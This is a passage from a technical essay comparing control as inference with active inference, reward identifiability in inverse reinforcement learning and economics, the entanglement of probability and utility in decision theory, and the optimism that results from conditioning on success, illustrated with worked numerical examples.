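Millidge and colleagues derived the quantity that each kind of agent optimises. Both agents favour plans with high expected reward, but each objective also has a term that the other lacks. In control as inference this is an *observation-ambiguity* term, the expected value of log p(o | s), which favours states where the agent can predict its observations. In active inference it is *information gain*, the expected KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after an observation from its beliefs before. The active-inference agent maximises this divergence. In control as inference, a similar divergence, between the agent's beliefs about the state and what its dynamics predict, counts as a cost. (This cost disappears under frozen dynamics, the rule that conditioning on success may change the policy but not the probabilities of what the world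 does.)

A hypothetical agent does not care about the colours of cards. It can look at a card it knows to be red, at a card of unknown colour in good light, or at that same card in the dark, where it is as likely to see the wrong colour as the right one. All rewards are 0, the preference prior gives each colour a probability of one half, and the dynamics are frozen.

| Plan | Information gain | Observation-ambiguity term | Probability in active inference | Probability in control as inference |
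|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known card | 0 | 0 | 25% | 40% |
| Unknown card, good light | 0.693 | 0 | 50% | 40% |
| Unknown card, dark | 0 | −0.693 | 25% | 20% |

The active-inference agent prefers the plan that teaches it something. The other agent is merely averse to the dark.

However, the ambiguity term does not follow from the assumption of success alone. If one sums over the observations the agent has not yet made, as the rules of probability require, the three plans are equally probable. The term appears because Millidge and colleagues condition on future observations as if the agent already had them, and then average over what they might be. A separate sensor model makes the term possible but does not require an agent to take it into account.

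Millidge later revised the explanation of the other difference. Active inference usually scores plans by their *expected free energy*, and he showed that the bonus for information gain comes from the definition of that score. He also tried a score he calls the *free energy of the future*, which more directly extends the quantity that perception minimises. With this score, an active-inference agent minimises information gain as well, and in effect tries to reach its goals while learning as little as possible. Its objective then matches that of control as inference, except that it lacks the ambiguity term. This difference depends on which distribution the agent biases. If it biases its distribution over hidden states instead of observations, the ambiguity term returns, and the goal takes the place of the divergence between believed and predicted states.

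The 2020 paper also describes a variant in which the two schemes coincide. In this "likelihood" variant, the agent biases p(o | s) itself. If the logarithm of the biased likelihood equals the reward, the objective is exactly that of control as inference in an ordinary Markov decision process, where the agent sees every state directly. The variant's agent does not see the states, but the reward replaces the sensor model in its objective. Similarly, *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) classifies one published version of active inference as control as inference with approximate posteriors.

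An active-inference agent can keep its sensor model. The controller in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has one factor for the sensor readings expected in each state and another for the readings the agent prefers. It needs no explicit reward function, yet its goal is in a separate factor. The degree of freedom is therefore lost only in particular active-inference models, and a modeller who restores it also separates the goal from world-knowledge again.

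Millidge connects the exogenous encoding with a familiar engineering design in which one module builds an accurate picture of the world and another plans towards whatever goal it is given. He connects the endogenous encoding with theories of the mind that treat perception and action as one continuous loop. He also notes that the two encodings may be able to express nearly the same goals, since the probability of optimality can be any function of states, actions and observations. Four other arguments for keeping the reward separate depend less on the details of the two objectives.

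### An observation that nobody makes

In ordinary inference the evidence could have been different. The doctor who diagnosed an illness from a rash might have found no rash, and would then have favoured the other illness. The optimality variable can also be "no", with probability 1 − exp(r), but the planning agent stipulates "yes" and never conditions on "no". An agent whose only options have rewards of −3 and −5 still assumes success, even though its own model gives that a probability of at most 5%. A doctor who kept seeing symptoms that were that rare according to the textbook would begin to doubt the textbook. The agent has no such reason to doubt its model, because it assumed its success rather than observing it.

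One reply is that conditioning doesn't require an observation. A meteorologist can calculate the probability of a flood given ten days of rain even when the sky is clear. The agent's calculation is legitimate for the same reason, but supposing success does not provide evidence of it. The agent still acts on its supposed success, whereas the meteorologist would not evacuate a town just because she had supposed ten days of rain.

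Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, give a more technical reply. They consider the optimality variable "merely a generalization" that lets one write any cost as a log-likelihood. If the cost is a distance from some target, one can drop the variable and treat the target as a noisy measurement, with the cost determining the amount of noise. They combine the real measurements so far and the targets for all later steps into a single series, so that the same algorithm estimates the past and plans the future. In their demonstration, the algorithm estimates the state of a simple system for 50 steps under random controls, then steers it. With little noise and a weak prior on the controls, it recovers the classical optimal solution.

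This shows that a goal can enter the calculation in the same way as a measurement. But the observation model has to change at the present moment, as Imohiosen and colleagues emphasise. Its spread represents sensor noise for times before the present, and how much the designer cares about missing the target for times after it. As time passes, real measurements replace the targets, including those the system missed. Someone must still specify which values are evidence and which are goals.

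In inverse reinforcement learning, someone's presumed success does serve as evidence. Ziebart's version uses the exponential rule to infer a person's reward from their actions. Suppose a diner prefers either tea or coffee by one unit of reward, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. A diner who follows the exponential rule picks the preferred drink 73% of the time. After one order of tea, the observer should be 73% sure that the diner prefers tea, and after three orders of tea, 95% sure. The observer can conclude this only by assuming that the diner tends to choose well.

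Here the observer infers the reward from the observed action, whereas the planning agent already has the reward and infers the action. The reply therefore shows that people can have ordinary beliefs about rewards and correct them with data, but not that wanting something is one of those beliefs. For example, an observer can become 95% sure that the diner prefers tea without wanting any tea.

### Changing the reward and keeping the world

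A delivery robot can receive a new address without needing a new map. In control as inference, this means replacing the reward while the dynamics stay fixed, and Millidge describes the scheme in these terms, with an accurate world-model that can serve arbitrary goals. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar claim about people, which Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, quote: "Any values can go with any credences". (A credence is a degree of belief.)

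The best reply is that any factor in a probabilistic model is replaceable. An engineer can change the robot's sensor model and keep its map, yet the sensor model still counts as a belief. The preference prior in active inference is also replaceable, as with the car that had to park on a hill. Being able to replace the goal therefore shows that it is a separate term, but not that it is a different kind of term.

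Defenders of the separate reward can answer that changing the sensor model without changing the sensor makes the robot's predictions worse, while giving the robot a new address doesn't worsen any of its predictions about the streets. This answer is convincing, but it depends on the further claim that data can correct the map but not the address.

The argument also applies only to agents that have the reward and the dynamics available as separate terms. Soft values combine the two. If the robot had stored only the soft values for the old address, it would have no separate map for calculating the values for a new address.

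### Direction of fit

Philosophers call the difference between correctable beliefs and uncorrectable goals a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief ought to change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world. Millidge relies on this difference in one of his own objectives, in which an agent matches its predicted future to a desired one. He assumes that the desired distribution stays fixed, so the agent can close the gap only by acting. If the agent could revise either distribution, it might lower its standards instead.

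Yon, Heyes and Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state cannot have both directions of fit at once. Some theories of the brain say that a person reaches for a mug by predicting, falsely at first, that their hand is already there, and that reflexes then make the prediction true. They object that one state cannot represent both that the hand is by the person's side and that the person would like it to be on the mug.

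Defenders of the single state answer by appealing to *precision*, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction relative to incoming evidence. If the prediction has enough weight, a mismatch leads to movement rather than a change of belief. Yon and colleagues object that more weight on the prediction means less weight on the evidence that could update it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence. They point out that people do monitor their movements while making them, for example when correcting a disturbed reach. This objection counts against the view that the brain never distinguishes beliefs from desires, but Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain might not distinguish them.

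The philosopher Colin Klein raises a related difficulty about learning, reported by Junker and colleagues. Suppose someone drinks when thirsty because they predict they will. Long periods of thirst without a drink must not weaken this prediction, or the person would stop seeking water. Yet the prediction has to change when the person learns that the water is contaminated. The theorist can add an exception for contaminated water, but would need a huge number of exceptions to cover all the situations a creature might meet. Klein thinks it is simpler to say that the person revises a desire and keeps their other beliefs. Andy Clark, who defends the prediction-only account, replies that desires are predictions, with different weights and timescales, of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. Junker and colleagues consider this a revision of our ordinary ideas about motivation.

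A Markov decision process can also represent the water example as a change in the dynamics. After learning about the contamination, the agent expects that drinking tap water is likely to cause illness, so it stops drinking it, although it values health and dislikes thirst exactly as before. Much of what looks like a change of desire is a change of belief about how to satisfy a desire, and a model with a separate reward can represent this without special exceptions.

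Junker and colleagues also argue that active inference already includes ordinary desires again. They divide prediction-based theories into two branches. In the "optimistic" branch, agents have only belief-like states and act because they predict favourable outcomes. In the "preference" branch, agents estimate their present state and then choose among policies by expected free energy, which depends partly on the outcomes they prefer. Such an agent can believe it is in one state and desire to be in another, which is how the standard philosophical theory, named after David Hume, explains action. Junker and colleagues conclude that theorists have to choose between having only one kind of mental state and explaining all of agency.

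The obvious objection is that agents do learn about rewards from data. In much of reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the reward function and estimates it from the rewards it receives. These estimates are beliefs, and the data correct them. But the data only tell the agent how much reward an action brings. They can't tell it that maximising reward was a mistake. Human tastes can change more deeply, as when someone comes to like olives, but a person who used to dislike olives was not in error about anything. (Philosophers who think there are facts about what is worth wanting would say that some desires can be mistaken. They would need to explain what evidence corrects them, since the equations of control as inference contain none.)

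### A likelihood with no natural scale

The usual theory of utility starts from choices between gambles, which don't determine the unit of utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between a shed for certain and an even chance of a house or untouched lumber. We can give the lumber, shed and house utilities of 0, 1 and 2, or equally well 0, 10 and 20. As on the building plot, the wanted probability of a house depends on which set we use, so the person's preferences alone don't determine it.

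Choosing the unit amounts to choosing the temperature, so the modeller must get the temperature from something other than the preferences. The logarithm of an ordinary likelihood can't be rescaled freely in this way. If the doctor doubled the logarithms of the two likelihoods, the model would predict the rash in 64% of cases of one illness and 4% of the other, instead of 80% and 20%. The doctor could use hospital records to show that the new figures were wrong.

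This objection applies only to the exponential translation. In Cooper's linear version, multiplying all the values by a positive constant leaves every probability of success unchanged, so his version needs no temperature.

For the exponential version, Imohiosen and colleagues treat the scale factor as an unknown and estimate it with an algorithm that alternates between inferring the trajectory and adjusting the factor to make the target readings as likely as possible. When the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise small, the scale mainly affects how widely the inferred actions spread around the best one. Estimating it is therefore a reasonable way to solve the control problem. But the targets are stipulated, so the estimate depends on how closely the system can approach them and does not reveal a strength of desire missing from the preferences.

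A better reply is that an agent may have preferences about more than outcomes. In Todorov's scheme, the agent is also penalized for departing from the passive dynamics. Multiplying only the state costs by five therefore describes an agent that will make more effort to avoid bad states, and so will choose differently. The temperature in this case sets how the agent trades effort against outcomes, and it can be as much a part of what the agent wants as the reward is.

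In other cases the temperature describes how reliably an agent acts on its preferences. If a diner orders tea 73% of the time, an observer using the exponential rule can infer that the reward difference divided by the temperature is 1. That ratio could come from a mild preference acted on reliably or a strong one acted on carelessly.

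## The view that behaviour fixes only a mixture of goals and beliefs

We can infer only the ratio of a preference to a temperature from the diner's orders, not either value separately. According to the third view, behaviour is generally ambiguous in this way, so goals and world-knowledge are separate in the formula but can't be fully recovered from behaviour.

Whether an agent's goal or belief is identifiable, meaning that an observer can recover it from behaviour, depends on what the observer is willing to assume. An observer can infer almost nothing about the agent's goals without any assumptions, but a good deal if they already know its beliefs, discount factor and temperature.

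### Moving terms within the formula

Some of the ambiguity exists before any behaviour is observed. Levine notes that replacing a non-uniform action prior with a uniform one and adding α log p(a | s) to the reward, where α is the temperature, leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between two routes but takes the left one 80% of the time out of habit. At a temperature of 1, a commuter with no habits who prefers the left route by 1.386 units of reward (the natural logarithm of 80/20) behaves identically.

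An observer could tell these commuters apart if the temperature fell and the habit stayed the same. At a temperature of 0.2, the commuter with the habit still goes left 80% of the time, while the one with the preference does so 99.9% of the time. But the observer would have to know that the habit does not itself weaken when more is at stake. (The same exchange affects fine-tuned language models, whose rewards are relative to a reference model.)

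One can likewise move all or part of the discount factor into the dynamics, as a chance that the process ends at each step. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step acts like one that discounts by 0.95 and expects the process to end with probability 5.3% at each step. Knowing how often the process really ends would show which description fits the agent only if the agent knew it too.

Economists usually assume a value for the discount factor, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention two results on inferring it from behaviour. Abbring and Daljord showed that one can recover the discount factor if the agent's beliefs are accurate and its rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues showed that one can recover both the rewards and the discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons.

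### What a policy determines

Dynamic discrete choice is a branch of economics that infers people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as when to replace a bus engine. Economists estimate these preferences to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data provide little evidence of what would happen if it stopped. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

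These economists derive the exponential policy differently. They assume that each action's reward has a random part, which the agent sees and the observer does not, and that the agent always takes the best action given both parts. If the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look to the observer exactly like those of a maximum-entropy agent. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories. No record of choices can therefore show whether an agent values randomness for its own sake or has reasons that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust doubt, on the basis of economic theory rather than the data, that people care about the entropy of their policies.

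In either model, with a temperature of 1,

log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

so the policy determines the differences between the Q-values in each state. In the two-step tree, the agent went left 59% of the time, which gives a difference of 0.355. This is indeed −0.645 minus −1. But a Q-value combines the reward for an action with everything the agent expects to follow from it. The figure of 0.355 doesn't show whether the agent likes going left, likes what it will find there, or merely believes that it will find something it likes.

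The policy's randomness helps the observer. If the agent always took its best action, its behaviour would show which action had the highest Q-value, but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward would then be consistent with any behaviour, since every action would be equally good.

Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of observed quantities. Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. They count

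1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknowns, for the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. With ten states and four actions there are 431 unknowns and 30 observed quantities. This count leaves out one reward per state, and it treats all 400 transition probabilities as free although they too must add up to one for each state and action. Correcting both points gives 401 unknowns, so the shortage of data is about as severe.

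Knowing the agent's beliefs doesn't remove the problem. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature exactly, and that the agent knows the dynamics too. That leaves 40 rewards to recover from 30 numbers, with one degree of freedom per state. They prove that one can assign any value v(s) to each state, and that exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

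r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v(s′)

If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the temperature times the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly by describing an agent that wants to act as it does and has nothing to gain from looking ahead.

The reward functions that fit a given policy are related by *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Shaping adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential, γ is the discount factor, and E is the expected value under the dynamics. After discounting, the Φ(s′) added at the next step cancels, in expectation, the γE[Φ(s′)] subtracted at this one. The agent's expected total reward therefore changes by an amount that depends only on where it starts,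 so its choices stay the same. According to Kang, two reward functions produce the same policy under the same dynamics and discount factor if and only if they differ by such a term. Kang credits the "only if" part to Magnac and Thesmar in economics and to Cao and colleagues in reinforcement learning.

### What a second environment adds

In the two-step tree, the first move has no reward and both options on the right give −1. A deposit of one unit on the right-hand branch turns this into a different goal, in which moving right costs 1 and both options there give 0. One agent dislikes what is on the right, and the other dislikes the move itself. They go left equally often, but they would respond differently to some changes in their circumstances:

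| Probability of choosing "left" | Original tree | Branches swapped | Discount factor of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 for choosing "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes what is on the right | 59% | 41% | 54% | 80% |
| Agent that dislikes moving right | 59% | 84% | 66% | 80% |

Swapping the branches makes "left" lead to the options that used to be on the right. The first agent changes its preferred move to reach the better options, whereas the second avoids moving right even more than before. An observer who had seen only the original tree could not have predicted which would happen. The observer could predict the effect of the bonus, because it adds a known amount to a known action and leaves the dynamics unchanged. Economists have identified classes of predictions that are the same for every reward function consistent with the data, and Rawat and Rust take this as a reason for optimism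 as well as caution.

Cao and colleagues show when a second set of observations is enough to recover the reward up to an added constant, which no behaviour could reveal because it doesn't affect any choice. The observer must watch two agents with the same reward function (or one agent twice) under different dynamics or discount factors. The two problems must also be *value-distinguishing*, which means roughly that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that potentials can make in both. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations to satisfy and only 20 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

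The theorem requires both policies to be known exactly. If they are estimated, small errors in them can lead to large errors in the reward when the two environments are nearly alike. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Suppose the second agent in the table pays its deposit on arriving at the right-hand options, whichever move takes it there. It would then go left 41% of the time after the swap, just like the first agent, and only the change in the discount factor would tell them apart. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well, and say this reveals structure that the simpler analysis misses.

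One might instead rule out rewards for actions and allow only rewards for being in a state. This restriction excludes the agent that dislikes moving right, but it is not always enough. Suppose a security guard works on two floors, and every move available to him takes him to the other floor. With a discount factor of 0.9, one could add 1 to the reward for every upstairs state and subtract 1.11 from the reward for every downstairs state without affecting any decision, because the guard cannot change how often he is on each floor. Cao and colleagues work out which dynamics exclude such cases. They also report Amin and Singh's result that, if an agent has no entropy term, one can watch it in several suitably chosen environments and recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant.

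Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn how much of a Q-value comes from immediate reward and how much from future value. One neural network imitates an expert, while a second learns to tell the imitator from the expert by scoring each step. The score is the sum of a reward and a shaping term that depends on the states before and after the step. Kang shows that in a deterministic world, even after perfect training, the score is only the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action, which the observer already knew. The reward can be recovered from the score only if the reward depends on the state alone, the states are sufficiently connected, and the imitator matches the expert exactly. The method can still be useful. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A robot trained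 by ordinary imitation failed completely, while one trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl.

### Anchoring a reward or a belief

Economists more often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, which they call an *anchor action*. The observer sees how often the agent takes the anchor. The more rarely the agent takes it, the better the alternatives must be, and this determines the soft value of the state:

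V(s) = r(s, anchor) + γ × the expected V(s′) after the anchor − log π(anchor | s)

Everything on the right is known except V itself, and Kang proves that these equations have exactly one solution. The differences between Q-values then give the rewards for all other actions.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because a model with a wrong anchor can still fit the observed policy, but the rewards it infers will be wrong. Suppose an observer of the first agent in the tree correctly assumes that moving left has no reward and that the best final option gives 0, but wrongly assumes that an option on the right also gives 0. The observer will conclude that the agent dislikes moving right and, after the branches are swapped, will expect it to choose "left" 84% of the time. The agent does so 41% of the time.

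Some anchors can be justified by facts outside the data. Lee and colleagues studied readers who buy fiction one episode at a time. A reader can always stop, which requires no payment and ends the process, so it is reasonable to anchor the reward for stopping at zero. With that reward fixed, they could separate a reader's enjoyment of an episode from the expectation that later ones would be better.

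The usual assumption about beliefs is *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from what happens. This removes 360 of the 401 unknowns counted above, but only by assuming what the agent believes, which is half of the question. If the agent has false beliefs, an observer using this method will attribute its mistakes to unusual tastes.

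One can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game. By assigning a win a reward of 1 and a loss 0, and by restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. (With trained agents, researchers can go further and vary the goal.)

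### The product of probability and utility

Decision theorists found the same problem in single choices, without any dynamics. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors, April and Autumn, who both thought that AI safety research had a 0.001% chance of success and that success would be worth 10 billion lives. This gives an expected value of 100,000 lives, so they preferred to fund a malaria charity. April then comes to believe that the chance of success is 10%. Autumn keeps her estimate of the chance but decides that future generations matter more, and now values success at 100 trillion lives. Both now calculate an expected value of 1 billion lives and switch their donations to AI safety research. Someone who saw only the donations couldn't tell that April had changed a belief and Autumn a value.

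In general, when an outcome may be worth more in one state of the world than in another, we can multiply the probability of each state by a positive weight and divide every utility in that state by the same weight without changing any choices, because each product of probability and utility stays the same. The weights can be any positive numbers that make the new probabilities add up to one. For example, a street seller might consider rain and sunshine equally likely. Umbrellas bring her 2 units of utility if it rains, ice cream brings 1 if it is sunny, and the wrong stock brings nothing, so her expected utilities are 1 for umbrellas and 0.5 for ice cream. A seller who puts the chance of rain at 25%, with utilities of 4 for umbrellas in rain and 2/3 for ice cream in sunshine, has the same expected utilities.

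The statistician Herman Rubin (1987) made this point in *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior*. His axioms of rational choice determine the product of probability and utility, but not each factor separately.

One reply is that new evidence will show when a person has the wrong probabilities. A commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* considers a founder whose startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but who would feel better thinking of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. Suppose the founder then receives evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. The true chance rises from 10% to 18%, which raises the expected profit to $1.64 billion. The founder's 90% rises to only 95%, but it would have to reach 164% to give the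 same expected profit.

This is good advice for founders, but it doesn't show that evidence resolves the ambiguity. The rule applies to all utilities, and the founder changed only the startup's profit, dividing it by nine. With the weights in this example, a safe $1 billion would have to count as $0.11 billion if the startup would have succeeded and as $9 billion if it would have failed. An agent with those utilities and a 95% estimate would accept any safe sum above $1.64 billion in exchange for the startup, just as it should. Bayesian learning multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence, and the weights still cancel. The problem with the second description is that it makes the same money worth 81 times as much if the startup would have failed as if it would have succeeded.

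The standard way to separate beliefs from goals, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Then someone who prefers winning $100 if it rains to winning $100 if it is sunny must think rain more likely. The assumption is reasonable for small sums but doubtful for large ones. An investor who buys bonds instead of shares may overestimate the chance of a crash because he grew up during one, or he may be saving for retirement and have more use for money after a crash than in a boom. Because a change in probability can stand in for a change in utility, professional traders often deliberately price assets as though losses were more probable than they are. The altered probabilities already account for how much people dislike losing, which simplifies the mathematics.

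Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that assuming constant utility is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, because the result depends on what is assumed to have constant utility. In a simplified version of their currency example, someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if one candidate wins an election and a ticket that pays $1 if the other wins. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the person considers the candidates equally likely to win. But suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the first candidate wins and 150 yen if the second does. The person must then also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If a yen has the same utility in both cases, and 150 yen are worth one and a half times as much as 100, the person gives the first candidate a 60% chance of winning. The person's choices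 fit both assumptions, so the observer has to choose between them on other grounds.

### When beliefs and values rotate together

In the examples so far, the states and the outcomes were different kinds of thing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which the agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the train", according to how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability V(X). The desirability of "X or Y", where X and Y exclude each other, is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far such a ranking determines the two functions. The same ranking also results from

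P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

under three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, so that V′ rises whenever V does. The factor cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition that has a positive probability, or some probabilities would become zero or negative. It must also equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to one.

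Suppose that someone thinks fine and bad weather are equally likely during a holiday, and assigns them desirabilities of 1 and −1. With a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for fine weather and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for bad weather. The new desirabilities are 1/1.5 = 0.67 and −1/0.5 = −2. The first description fits someone with no particular expectations, and the second fits an optimist who would be only mildly pleased by fine weather but badly upset by bad weather. Both descriptions give the holiday as a whole a desirability of 0, between those of the two kinds of weather.

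Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (2018) explains the transformation geometrically. It draws each proposition X as an arrow with horizontal length P(X) and vertical length P(X) × V(X), so the arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, V(X). If two propositions exclude each other, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "one or the other". If one rotates all the arrows by the same angle, and none passes the vertical, the order of their slopes stays the same and they still add correctly. (In general one must also rescale the arrows to make the probabilities add up to one.) The ranking of propositions therefore stays the same, though every probability and desirability may change, so the division between belief and value depends on where one draws the axes.

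Giving the agent new evidence doesn't help separate its goals from its beliefs either. After learning that E is true, the agent ranks X by the desirability of "X and E", which its original ranking already included.

However, the freedom is narrower than with state-dependent utility, where the weights could be anything. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. An observer can therefore recover an agent's relative confidence in equally desirable propositions from its preferences, even if not its confidence in things it hopes for or fears. If propositions can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, c has to be zero, because any other value would make some of the new probabilities negative, and the probabilities are then unique. An observer can also ask the agent which propositions it thinks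 more likely. If the holidaymaker says that fine and bad weather are equally likely, and the observer trusts the answer, c again has to be zero.

In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), Wei Dai asked why we should expect preferences to divide into beliefs and values. Part of the question is why preferences should have the mathematical structure of expected utility at all. The other part is why, given that structure, we represent it with a probability function and a utility function when other representations would yield the same decisions. The division matters, he pointed out, because we think of beliefs as right or wrong to a greater degree than values. Someone who wants to correct a person's errors while respecting their values needs to distinguish the person's beliefs from their values.

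One answer to Dai's second question is based on how an agent learns rather than what it chooses. The commenter who described the startup founder also said that we know of no better way to get the right combination of probability and utility than to get each one right individually. A person with an accurate estimate of the chance of rain can use it to decide about umbrellas, picnics and laundry, whereas a stored product of probability and utility is useful for only one of these decisions. This is a good reason to build agents that store the two separately, or to expect evolution to have done so. But the separation is internal, and an agent built this way could still behave just like one that stored only the products.

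### Agents that may choose badly

All of these results assume that the agent chooses well given its goals and beliefs, apart from some randomness. People often don't, so one might try to infer their goals and their habits of reasoning together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring both makes the ambiguity much worse. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. The diner who orders tea 73% of the time may like tea and usually choose well. Or he may prefer coffee and usually choose badly, or care about neither and follow a fixed habit. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the diner's observed policy.

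Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Describing an agent as systematically picking what it dislikes takes only two more minus signs than describing it as picking what it likes, one in the reward and one in the planner, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. A planner that ignores the reward and reproduces the observed behaviour is simpler than a realistic account of human desires and biases. Skalse and Abate summarise the result as showing that a learner biased towards the joint simplicity of reward and planner will always face such degenerate solutions.

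The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity alone can't identify the right explanation, but it leaves open that some explanations are better than others. Most of us would reject the explanation that the diner hates tea and keeps ordering it by mistake, because we assume that people tend to get what they want in easy choices and that their complaints are sincere. The exponential rule includes a similar assumption, because its temperature must be positive. With a temperature of −1, an agent that preferred coffee by one unit would order tea 73% of the time.

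Observers therefore have to make assumptions about how people choose, and the most common ones are false. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while psychologists have found that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic and that many people are sensitive to risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties. Other researchers have built psychological findings into their models by hand. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, inaccurate models of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

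## Does conditioning on success distort beliefs about the world?

Control as inference models how agents choose. When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent that assumes it will succeed also concludes that chance events will go its way. The three views first differ here, because an agent that treats its reward exactly like evidence makes bad decisions in such cases.

### A gamble worked through

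Suppose that an agent can take a safe action with a reward of −1, or a risky one that leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10. The risky action gives −5 on average, so a sensible agent would usually avoid it. To condition on success, we extend the earlier message rule by averaging over the possible next states:

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × β(s′)

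The message for the safe action is exp(−1), or 0.36788. The message for the risky action is half of exp(0) plus half of exp(−10), or 0.50002. If the action prior is uniform, the agent takes the risk with probability 0.50002/(0.50002 + 0.36788), or 57.6%.

Bayes' rule also gives the probability of each next state, given success:

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) × β(s′) / (the sum of the same product over all next states)

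Conditioning on success raises the probability of the good outcome after the risky action from 0.5 to 0.5/0.50002, or 0.99995. Under these beliefs, the agent's expected loss from the gamble is close to zero. Its policy has an expected average reward of −0.42, but the actual average is −3.30.

If many agents took the gamble, 0.99995 would be the correct figure for the share of successful ones that had been lucky. The same selection of lucky outcomes affects sequence models that imitate successful records. It is a mistake to use the figure as a forecast when deciding whether to gamble.

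Taking logarithms of the message gives a new version of the Bellman equation, where E is the average over next states under the true dynamics:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

The usual version averages the values themselves:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Levine calls the first rule optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the average of exponentials even if terrible outcomes are likely. The risky action has a Q-value of −0.693 under the first rule and −5 under the second. The first value stays close to log 0.5 whether the bad outcome is worth −10 or −1,000,000. Under the same rule, a plan that needs ten fair coins to all land heads, and ends in catastrophe otherwise, has a Q-value of −6.93. The agent slightly prefers this plan to a certain loss of 7, even though the plan succeeds less than once in a thousand tries.

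Lowering the temperature doesn't help. When chance is involved, it brings the exact policy closer to always taking the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is:

| Temperature | Exact conditioning: takes the risk | Exact conditioning: belief that the risk will turn out well | Usual Bellman rule: takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.0% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 99.995% | 1.8% |
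| 0.2 | 98.7% | almost 100% | 0.0000002% |

At a temperature of 10 the two rules nearly agree, but only because both agents choose almost at random.

### Luck at a price

Levine explains the optimism by comparing the agent to one that can control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the altered probabilities and the real ones. In the gamble, raising the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.99995 incurs a penalty of 0.693 and improves the average reward from −5 to almost 0. Because the gain is larger than the penalty, an agent that could change the probabilities this way would be right to do so.

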